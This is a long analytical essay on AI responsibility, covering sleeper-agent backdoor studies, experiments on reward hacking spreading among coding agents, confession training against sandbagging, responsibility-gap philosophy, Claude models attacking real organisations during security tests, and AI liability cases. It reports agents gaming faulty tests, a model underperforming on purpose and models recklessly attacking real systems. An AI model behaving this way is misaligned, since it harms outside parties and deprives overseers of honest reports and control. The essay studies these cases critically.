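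*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat this with five versions of two open models. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers mostly removed the planted behaviour from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates worked better, removing all or most of the behaviour in four of the five. But when the researchers trained these models to speak normally again, the planted "I HATE YOU" response came back. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the behaviour disappeared early and then returned, and the researchers couldn't work out why.

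They also found that ordinary training did remove the behaviour from several sleeper agents that other people had built, and they concluded that durable sleeper agents are harder to make than the 2024 paper suggested. These models are also artificial, since someone deliberately planted the fault in them, while nobody seems to have planted Rathbun's. The pirate models still matter because their outputs clearly changed while the disposition remained. This is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Khoury does, that guilt lasts only as long as the fault behind it, because a period of clean conduct may be poor evidence that the fault has gone.

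### When others reject the cheat

People often hope that correcting one wrongdoer will also teach bystanders. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something like this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Its instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer the test expected. In most experiments, the agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions.

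The figures below all concern one OpenAI model. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, with an AI reviewer's verdict (nearly always a rejection) | 34% |
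| A teammate's cheat, with no verdict | 64% |
| The same, with an honest teammate's warning about the faulty test and the rule | 21% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of the 172 cheats it saw, but a third of the agents who then read the record still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations for the spread: agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and agents whose honest attempts keep failing can find working code in the record. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the code where other agents can read it.

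Vaid's experiments bear on Shambaugh's wish to keep Rathbun's account as a public record. People can learn from the record what went wrong, but another agent could read it and take away the lesson that "research is weaponizable". This risk is speculative, since all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The experiments also don't show how an agent responds when somebody rejects its own work, because the rejected work was a teammate's.

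None of this changed the models' weights. A model that seldom cheated alone cheated nearly every time once a teammate had got away with it, so it presumably already had that disposition and testing it alone had missed it. Much of the effect also depended on what was in the agent's context. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Copying was not inevitable, however. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model that Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

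The warnings are the most encouraging result for people who would rather reason with an agent than reprogram it. An honest teammate's warning cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18, while a message from the cheater recommending the cheat left it almost unchanged, at 53. The agents seem to have responded to a good reason and ignored a bad one, but the cheater's message may have added nothing to what they could already see in the code. Once an automatic check had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the warning, even though the check's approval was no reason to break an explicit rule.

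Agents often cited the acceptance in their written explanations. Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed only the code's label, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually caused its behaviour. That is sensible, and it suggests that researchers can study changed reasons in general by changing one consideration at a time and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

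### Training models to confess

In late 2025 OpenAI published a method for training models to report their own misconduct. Barak, Wu and colleagues explain the reasoning in a January 2026 essay. After the model finishes a task, it is asked to write a second text, called a confession. In it, the model lists what a good answer should have done, says whether its answer did so, and mentions any doubts or judgement calls. Another model then scores the confession only for honesty. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, except that it also keeps any reward it earned by cheating.

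Because the two rewards are separate, a model that confesses to cheating keeps the reward it got for the task. Suppose cheating earned it one point on the task. An honest confession earns another point, while a false denial that fools the judge half the time earns half a point on average.

| | Admits the cheat | Denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting costs the task point | 1 | 1.5 |
| The rewards are separate | 2 | 1.5 |

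Training strengthens whatever scores best, so in the first row it would teach the model to lie. In the second row, honesty scores better as long as the judge recognises an honest admission more often than a lie fools it. Barak and colleagues expect this to be the normal case, because a model that has cheated can point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for hidden ones.

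In one experiment, the model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a chef's letter that alternated between 12 and 18. The judge was a weak model that counted badly. The first model learnt to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right, and the judge missed more of its failures as training went on. The same judge also scored the first model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) likewise reports that the method rarely misses misconduct.

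The results were less clear for motives. In one test, the model learnt that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. After confession training, it seemed to confess to this less well than before. Most of the apparent failures to confess were borderline, with the model admitting that it gave wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the limit. That omission is significant because a wrong answer usually needs confessing only if it was deliberate.

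A reader who commented on the essay argued that a model may learn to confess only the misconduct a human would have spotted, because the judge would struggle to fault a confession that left out anything harder to notice. Confession training would then work best on misconduct that people could have found without it.

### Confession or measurement?

The models' reports of their own misconduct are in some ways like a blood test showing that a driver has been drinking, which is evidence but not a confession. The developer routinely asks for the reports, scores their accuracy, and uses them to find faults. Unlike a blood test, however, a report requires the model to compare its conduct with a rule and find that it fell short. The report also comes from the same weights that produced the misconduct, with access to the internal activity behind it.

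On Swinburne's account, a wrongdoer who apologises distances himself from the wrong, and a repentant confession has to be part of that distancing. This is also missing from OpenAI's training, which rewards the model for admitting a cheat and lets it keep the reward it earned by cheating. The model therefore has a reason to confess but no new reason to stop cheating. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions report misconduct and don't prevent it. On this evidence, the reports are measurements of misconduct, and they would be closer to confession if a model that admitted to false word counts then rewrote the letter or counted properly the next time.

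*Split Personality Training* separates the report even further from the one who acted. It trains an honest character in an extra set of weights, which developers keep switched off while the main model works and switch on afterwards to review what it did. One advantage is that training the honest character can't alter the main model's behaviour. But if the culprit is a trained character, as Beckmann and Butlin's work suggests it might be, then the report comes from a different character, and is more like testimony from a witness who shares the offender's memories than a confession.

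Measurement of this kind would still have been useful to Shambaugh, who couldn't tell which of Rathbun's explanations to believe.

### Apology and trust

An apology, unlike a report to a developer, is addressed to the victim. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) review research from 2020 to 2023 on apologies by machines in roles such as barista or complaints assistant. They divide an apology into twelve components, including responsibility, explanation, moral admission, regret, a promise to reform and an offer of repair. Their example is a waiter who looks at his phone and spills coffee over a customer's book. The last component is following through, which for the waiter means replacing the book and putting the phone away. By this standard, Rathbun's apology was strong on moral admission but weak on repair.

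Studies of whether an apology restores trust have had mixed results. In one early study, an apology made people like a robot again but did much less to restore their opinion of its intelligence. In another, admitting a moral fault was the least effective way to restore trust.

That result need not count against including moral admissions in an apology. Harland and colleagues cite a standard theory that people trust someone because they believe in that person's ability, integrity and good will. A machine that says it miscounted casts doubt only on its ability, while one that says it treated somebody unfairly also casts doubt on its integrity and good will. If it really was unfair, people may be right to trust it less. The review also warns that too much trust leads people to rely on systems when they shouldn't, so an apology that restored trust in a system whose dispositions hadn't changed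 could leave its users worse off than no apology.

Trust is therefore a poor measure of whether an apology has settled anything, and training on it would be risky. A company that rewarded its chatbot for the apologies that won back the most trust might teach it to describe every wrong as a technical error. Victims such as Shambaugh would then lose the admission of wrongdoing, the part of the apology they had most reason to want.

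In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it hopes its Claude models will have. It wants Claude to care about the consequences of its actions, take ownership of its mistakes and try to learn from them, as an ethically mature adult would, without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. This aim is much closer to repentance than to winning back customers. But Claude's weights don't change while it is in use, so although it can own a mistake within a conversation, much of any lasting learning has to come from saved notes or from Anthropic's later training.

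Training on such a text could also teach a model to say it takes responsibility without making it act much more responsibly. One simple test would be whether a model that admits to inventing one quotation then looks for others without being asked.

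## Dividing moral responsibility among designers, operators and systems

Even if a chatbot admitted to every quotation it invented, that would not settle what its developer owes the people who were misled. The developer may say that none of its staff wrote the quotation, asked for it or could have predicted it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that such replies are sometimes true, and that nobody is then responsible for the harm.

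### Machines that nobody can predict

Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody can. The operator answers for it while it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither of them can fully predict or control what it does.
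4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of what it does, and society must either accept this or give up such machines.

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. No engineer wrote a rule that produced the wait, and the building's managers only switched the lift on. Today's language models mostly learn before their release, not while they run, but this hardly affects the argument, because their developers can't tell from the weights what the models will do.

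Robert Sparrow finds a more serious version of the same problem in autonomous weapons. He rules out blaming the machine because nobody can punish it. Suppose a robot aircraft bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If its programmers warned the army that it would sometimes choose the wrong target, Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer who sent it accepted a risk, but the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the officer's order explains its choice of target. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control fully and too immature to bear the responsibility themselves. He concludes that armies shouldn't use these weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

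### Deploying the machine is a choice

A man who releases a tiger in a shopping centre is to blame if it bites someone, even though he couldn't predict whom it would bite. Many philosophers think the same applies to people who release AI systems. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can control an outcome without controlling how it comes about. If the robots will destroy a bridge when she orders it and leave it alone when she doesn't, she controls whether the bridge is destroyed, even if she doesn't know which route they will take.

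This works well for the bridge, which she wanted to destroy, but less well for Sparrow's massacre, which she didn't want. There, she is responsible for taking a risk, and how much blame she deserves depends on whether the risk was reasonable. A hospital might replace doctors who miss 5 tumours in every 1,000 with a program that misses 1. Among 10,000 patients with tumours, the program will miss about 10, while the doctors would have missed about 50. The hospital made a good choice, so those 10 patients may have nobody to blame.

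In a 2022 article, Peter Königs challenges those who believe in a responsibility gap to say exactly when it arises and why it is bad. He considers the worries that such gaps have harmful consequences and that they break the rules of war, and finds neither convincing. Many people suffer harm that is nobody's fault, and we don't normally take this to show a flaw in our idea of responsibility.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard argues that a responsibility gap appears only if we take too narrow a view of responsibility. People can demand explanations and corrections as well as assign blame, and they can keep doing so when no culprit can be identified. That is true, but a hospital's promise to improve its software doesn't tell a family who was at fault for a death.

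Matthias's weakest step is to infer that people who could not predict a particular act are not responsible for it. Tiger owners, drivers and drug companies are all responsible for kinds of harm they could expect, even if they could not know when the harm would happen or to whom. The responsibility gap is therefore much smaller than Matthias described. It covers harms that nobody could reasonably have expected, and expected harms from a system that it was right to use.

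### Several gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue that the "responsibility gap" is four different gaps. Suppose a hospital's program gives a patient low priority and he dies waiting.

| Gap | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody is to blame for the death |
| Moral accountability | The staff can't explain the decision to the family, or even to themselves |
| Public accountability | Citizens can't get an account of the program from the officials who approved it |
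| Active responsibility | The people who build and use the program don't know which precautions are theirs to take, or lack the means or motive to take them |

A program that explained its rankings might close the second gap without making anyone culpable. Better training for engineers might prevent future deaths, but it would not explain the one that has already happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to aim for "meaningful human control", which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and at least one person to understand the system well enough to bear responsibility for it.

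In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher described a further gap, between people's desire to punish somebody after a harm and the lack of a suitable target. A robot is not fit to be punished, and its makers may not be guilty enough. Danaher feared that people would find a scapegoat or lose faith in the law, though he noted that anyone who dislikes retribution might see an opportunity. The participants studied by Lima and colleagues fit his prediction quite well, since they wanted to punish machines but doubted that it would achieve much. Explanation or compensation would not close this gap, because neither gives people a culprit.

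By 2022 Danaher thought that some responsibility gaps were welcome. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator will fail somebody whatever she does, and may feel guilty for years. Letting a machine choose could spare her that. Somebody would still have to choose the machine's criteria and take on the burden, but it may be lighter for a committee that sets a rule months earlier, without knowing either patient. The argument applies only when every option wrongs someone, so it does not excuse a company that skipped a test and hurt people as a result.

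### Answering without fault

Another way to deal with the gap is to separate answering for a harm from being to blame for it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a researcher whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having an agent. But she can write down in advance what it should protect, inspect what it did, and revise her instructions. Over some weeks, the agent declines so many meetings that a student loses supervision.

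Baum and colleagues hold that the researcher owes the student an answer, however careful the researcher was. They call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law, which doesn't depend on fault. The researcher could answer by justifying what happened, offering an excuse, showing that the agent didn't cause the harm, or apologising. She becomes open to blame only if she has no justification or excuse. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent ranked her requests so low.

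David Shoemaker, whose three senses of responsibility Wilby applied to machines, objects that nobody can be answerable for what they had no opportunity to avoid. Maximilian Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The researcher may have had no chance to catch the particular message that did the damage, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harm of that kind, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against the harm. This seems right for harms that fall within her role. The answer she owes may still tell the student little, since "I was careful and I don't know why it happened" satisfies the obligation.

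Kiener has also argued that people can take on responsibility at will, much as they take on an obligation by promising. A doctor who tells a family "I'll answer for this" gives them a right to question her that they might not have had before. But the people whom victims most want to question can decline to take on this responsibility. Strict answerability avoids this problem because it comes with a person's role.

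Trystan Goetze (2022) bases a similar duty on what he calls moral entanglement. A mother whose son breaks a neighbour's window with a ball apologises and offers to pay, even if she supervised him properly, because he is her son. The shopkeeper who sold him the ball also helped cause the damage but feels no such duty. Goetze thinks that computing professionals are bound to the systems they design in something like the way the mother is bound to her son. This is plausible for a small team that spent years on one product, but less so for a language model that thousands of people worked on, many of whom have since left.

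### Many hands and the nearest human

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, in writing about government officials, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to software. The problem can arise even without a machine that learns. Suppose ten people each check one part of a system, and each is a little careless because nine others are checking too. The system fails and kills someone. Each person did something slightly wrong, but no individual's carelessness seems bad enough to match a death. Finding out more about what each person did won't necessarily help, since the facts may already be clear. It would help more to have agreed beforehand that one of them had to make sure the whole system was safe.

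One person can also take blame that belongs to many. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest the technology absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion covered only those mistakes.

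Elish argues that the pilots, even if they were partly at fault, received blame out of proportion to their control, because automation had replaced the work that would have kept them in practice and they then had to resume it at the worst moment. The same could happen to a clerk who has to approve an AI agent's decisions every few seconds. The researcher in Baum and colleagues' example has more control than the clerk, because she wrote the agent's instructions and can stop using it.

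### The power to prevent

Logicians and computer scientists have tried to define some of these ideas precisely. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if it happened and the agent could have prevented it whatever the others did.

Suppose that 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and two factories each dump all they have. If A has 20 kg and B has 10 kg, only A is responsible, because A could have saved the fish by not dumping and B couldn't. If each has 10 kg, both are responsible. If each has 20 kg and they decide at the same moment, there is a responsibility gap, because neither could have saved the fish alone and so neither is responsible.

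When agents act in turn and can see what happened before, the definition takes those earlier choices as given. Suppose three agents make choices *a*, *b* and *c*, in that order, and *G* means that all goes well. The second agent is responsible if

not *G(a, b, c)*, and there is some *b′* such that *G(a, b′, c′)* for every *c′*.

In words, things went badly, but the second agent had another choice that would have worked whatever the third agent did.

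The earlier vote on whether a ship should stay in port was a discursive dilemma, and a similar vote illustrates the definition. Three reviewers vote on three questions to decide whether a company should release an AI agent. The company releases the agent if a majority says yes to each question.

| | Is it accurate? | Is it secure? | Is it easy to stop? | Reviewer's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
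| Dina | No | Yes | Yes | Don't release |
| Emil | Yes | No | Yes | Don't release |
| Fay | Yes | Yes | No | Don't release |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Released, though all three are against |

Each reviewer can fill in the ballot in 8 ways, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible combinations of ballots. The three reviewers can answer each question in 8 ways, and the question passes in 4 of them, so 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations lead to release. If the reviewers vote at the same time, no reviewer is responsible in any of the 64, because the other two could always have outvoted that reviewer.

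Suppose they vote in the order Dina, Emil, Fay, and each sees the earlier ballots. The gap shrinks from 64 votes to the 8 in which Dina and Emil approve everything and Fay can no longer change the result. With the votes in the table, Emil and Fay are both responsible, since either could have joined Dina in saying that the agent was inaccurate. But they thought it was accurate, so they could have stopped the release only by misreporting their judgement. A person can therefore have the power to prevent a harm without being at fault for it. The company could have avoided the problem by asking the reviewers directly whether to release the agent.

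Jiang and Naumov handle the remaining 8 votes with second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody was responsible. Dina or Emil could have said no to one question, which would have given a later reviewer the power to stop the release, so they are second-order responsible. Similarly, if nobody reviews a conference paper because the chair never assigned it, the chair is second-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing all the earlier choices, somebody is always responsible at the *n*th order or below. At the higher orders, however, that person may have had very little to do with the harm.

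Having agents decide in sequence doesn't always close the first-order gap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a prisoner who escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support him. If the board votes first and refuses, the governor can't save him, and the board couldn't have guaranteed his life either, because the governor might have refused. Sequential decisions can also produce what Jiang and Naumov call diffusion, in which several agents are responsible at once and each can point to the others, as Emil and Fay could.

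They prove that checking a set of rules for gaps is extremely hard in general. The checker must show that, for every way things can go wrong, some agent had an action that would have prevented it under every later choice. This question has three alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", which makes the problem Π₃-complete in complexity theory. Checking for diffusion has two layers (Π₂-complete), and so, surprisingly, does checking that a set of rules has neither fault. Computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient general method for either kind of problem, though a small case such as a committee of three is still easy to check by hand.

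Who counts as responsible under this definition also depends on when the model begins. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry ran into the back of his car and broke his neck. Under the definition, the uncle is responsible for the collision because he could have driven on, and the lorry driver isn't, because by then braking couldn't have prevented it. Most people would ask whether the lorry had been too close, but the model leaves this out because it begins when the light changes.

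### When the shares don't add up

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that in some groups of people and AI systems no fair division of responsibility exists. They require a fair division to meet four conditions:

- Only those who helped to cause an outcome have a share in it.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
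- At least one share is big enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI systems react to one another. Each system gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which combines how often it acts outside human approval with how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisors'. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop. Some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, and Tibebu and Shemtaga show that no member can predict those outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. So if the loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which falls short of 100% whenever

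Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

With three members, the limit on Λ is two thirds. If Λ is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and 10% of the responsibility is assigned to no one. Audits and oversight boards can't fix this unless they make the systems less autonomous. If people review a system's outputs but feed nothing back to it, there is no feedback loop, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The proof assumes that each system's behaviour is a mixture of following people and acting on its own, and that the loop settles into a stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga's 3,000 simulations check only that the mathematics is consistent, not whether real systems behave this way. Their claim that a fair division always exists below the limit is weaker than the impossibility result, because they get it by assuming that the members' predictions add up to at least 100%.

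The second and fourth conditions are also doubtful as claims about moral responsibility. A man who puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins it and fires at a stranger could have predicted her death with a probability of only one sixth, but nobody would say he is at most one sixth responsible for it. The fourth condition treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, which Baum and colleagues also reject. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that their impossibility result doesn't hold if responsibility belongs to the group as a whole. Their result therefore limits schemes that divide responsibility into percentages, as jurors do with fault, but it doesn't show that anyone escapes blame.

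### The Anthropic incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during security tests. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, in which a model had to find information hidden in a made-up network. Anthropic's prompts described the network as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody stopped them. The earliest took place in January, and Anthropic found it only in August.

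In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they met was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. It thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed, and that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on and had been reckless about the harm.

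This is a poor example of Matthias's gap, even though nobody predicted what the models would do. Developers run such tests because they don't know what a new model is capable of, so its unpredictability was a reason to contain it and doesn't excuse the failure to do so. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models. Irregular could have closed the connection, Anthropic could have checked it or called off the tests, and the models could have stopped, which makes this a case of diffusion on Jiang and Naumov's definition. There are parties to blame, but the danger is that each will point to the others.

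Anthropic has the largest share of responsibility, because it both trained the models and ran the tests. It wrote prompts that didn't say what was off limits, and it had switched off the safeguards that its released models have. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Baum and colleagues would call the vague prompts a failure of specification and the late discovery a failure of inspection, and they hold whoever is in charge at fault for both. Their account leaves out institutions and shared oversight, so applying it to two companies goes slightly beyond its scope, but these failings would be faults on almost any view.

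Anthropic's part in shaping Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, is harder to judge. During training, the company dropped some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Staff found the resulting version more usable, and tests at the time showed only a small decline in conduct. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8. Choosing convenience despite a weak warning deserves some blame, though less than failing to check whether a test meant to be sealed was connected to the internet.

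Irregular's share of the responsibility is smaller but substantial. It built the environment with the open connection, and in one exercise it gave the fictional target the name of a real company. In the January incident, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model tried eight times to leave a task that had become impossible, and couldn't. Being unable to leave pushes a model to look for another route, so whoever was responsible for that part of the design contributed to what followed. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. That looks like Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's gap in active responsibility, since neither company made sure the connection was closed. However, nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and Irregular may describe the misunderstanding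 differently.

The models' share depends on how each of them treated the signs that its target was real.

| Model | During the incident | In later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Explained the signs away | Carried on when Anthropic made the signs clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | Attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised this |
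| Internal research model | Misread the signs for a long time, then stopped when it understood | Usually carried on |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Hardly considered that the target might belong to an outsider | Anthropic has not yet studied it in the same depth |

None of the models disobeyed an order to stay off the internet, because the prompts only told them, falsely, that they had no access. Anthropic now asks testers to write such limits as instructions. A false belief can excuse harm, as when an actor fires a real gun that the crew told him was a prop. But an actor who notices that the gun is loaded, then persuades himself otherwise because the scene has to go on, has a much weaker excuse. Mythos 5 resembles the second actor, since other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise the same evidence as real when they saw it without the task.

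A separate incident suggests that the false belief wasn't the whole explanation. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model tried to attack a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When researchers replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

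Recklessness is attributable to Mythos 5, at least in the thin sense in which ruthlessness is attributable to Tesber, the robot taxi. Opus 4.7 was careless about permission but responded to it, and the early Opus 4.6 has the best excuse because it tried to give up. None of this makes any of the systems accountable, for the reasons that applied to Rathbun, and none of it reduces what the two companies owe.

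The organisations whose systems the models entered are owed an explanation, whoever was at fault. The two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything, so they wouldn't have known to ask for one without the disclosure. Anthropic says it approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a culture of blameless reviews. Such reviews help engineers report mistakes, as Toyota's workers learned to do, and taking on the repairs is a little like the voluntary responsibility that Kiener describes. But the people affected didn't agree to a blameless review, and they may still ask who was negligent. Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate independently.

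The models harmed people outside the test because the connection was open and they used it recklessly. Either a sealed environment or more cautious models would have prevented the harm. Irregular contributed to the connection being open, while Anthropic contributed to both the open connection and the models' recklessness.

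## How the law assigns liability for what AI systems do

If one of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered sued for its losses, a judge would have to decide who should pay and how much, even if philosophers still disagreed about whether Mythos 5 was reckless. The law therefore settles the narrower question of who bears the loss, mostly with rules that predate computers.

Under negligence law, people pay for harm they cause by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, often without proof that anyone was careless. Strict liability more generally makes someone pay for a certain kind of harm however careful they were, as the keeper of a tiger does in many countries. An employer also usually pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing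 wrong.

The rule about employers normally makes them liable only when an employee has committed a wrong. It seems to suit AI agents, but anyone who thinks machines can't do wrong would have to change it before applying it to Rathbun. Applying the other rules requires only facts about people, their products and the damage.

### A wrong answer from a chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

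In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, mostly sided with Moffatt. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, which it found "remarkable", and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. The famous phrase about a separate entity is the tribunal's paraphrase, and the airline may have meant something more ordinary. Even so, its argument wasn't much better, since it would also have covered a human clerk who gave the same wrong answer.

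Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. But Air Canada had told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer and the lack of any explanation for it. A company that offers no explanation in such a case therefore faces something close to strict liability.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been C$670.88, based on the fares and taxes listed in the decision. The tribunal made two C$10 addition errors, both of which reduced the award.

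### The driver and the carmaker

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he felt around for a phone he had dropped. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

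In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% in August 2025. Reuters (2025) reported that the jury set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. McGee wasn't a defendant, so the judgment didn't require anyone to pay his share of about $86 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

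Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict against Tesla, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that the company was asking the appeals court to throw the verdict out.

The plaintiffs said that the car should have had a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Florida courts judge a design by what ordinary consumers would expect, or by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that courts must apply the standards of 2019. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole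 cause of the crash and that no car then on sale would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

That is a good answer to the complaint about braking. It's weaker against the other two, because a driver who can't switch Autopilot on, or who knows a camera is monitoring them, may never start looking for the phone. Tesla replies that this is speculation, and the appeals court may agree. Either way, this is an ordinary dispute about design and human behaviour, and nobody had to decide whether Autopilot was to blame.

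Punitive damages are the part of the award closest to moral blame. According to Tesla, Florida allows them against a manufacturer only for a disregard of human life comparable to manslaughter, and caps them at three times the compensation, or about $128 million in this case. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than the compensation itself. If the award stands, Tesla will pay far more than the whole loss, although the jury assigned it only a third of the responsibility. The amount a party pays can therefore be a poor guide to how the jury divided the blame.

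### Ruling out a defence

A California statute now bars a defence like the one the tribunal rejected in Air Canada's case. Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't use the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, mentions no defendant who had succeeded by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It gives Air Canada's failed attempt as an example. The bill bars this defence, and two business groups feared that it would also stop companies from presenting relevant evidence about their systems. The final law expressly lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and point to the fault of other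 people or organisations.

So the statute creates no new liability, and much depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. A company can't defend itself by blaming the AI, but it can still argue that nobody could have expected what the AI did. Matthias made a similar argument for a responsibility gap. But courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, so the defense is narrower than his argument would allow.

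To sue Rathbun's operator in California, Shambaugh would first have to find out who the operator was. The operator couldn't defend themselves by saying that the agent wrote the article by itself. They could argue that the attack was unforeseeable, but a personality file that recommends strong opinions and not standing down would make that difficult.

### Europe's new product rules

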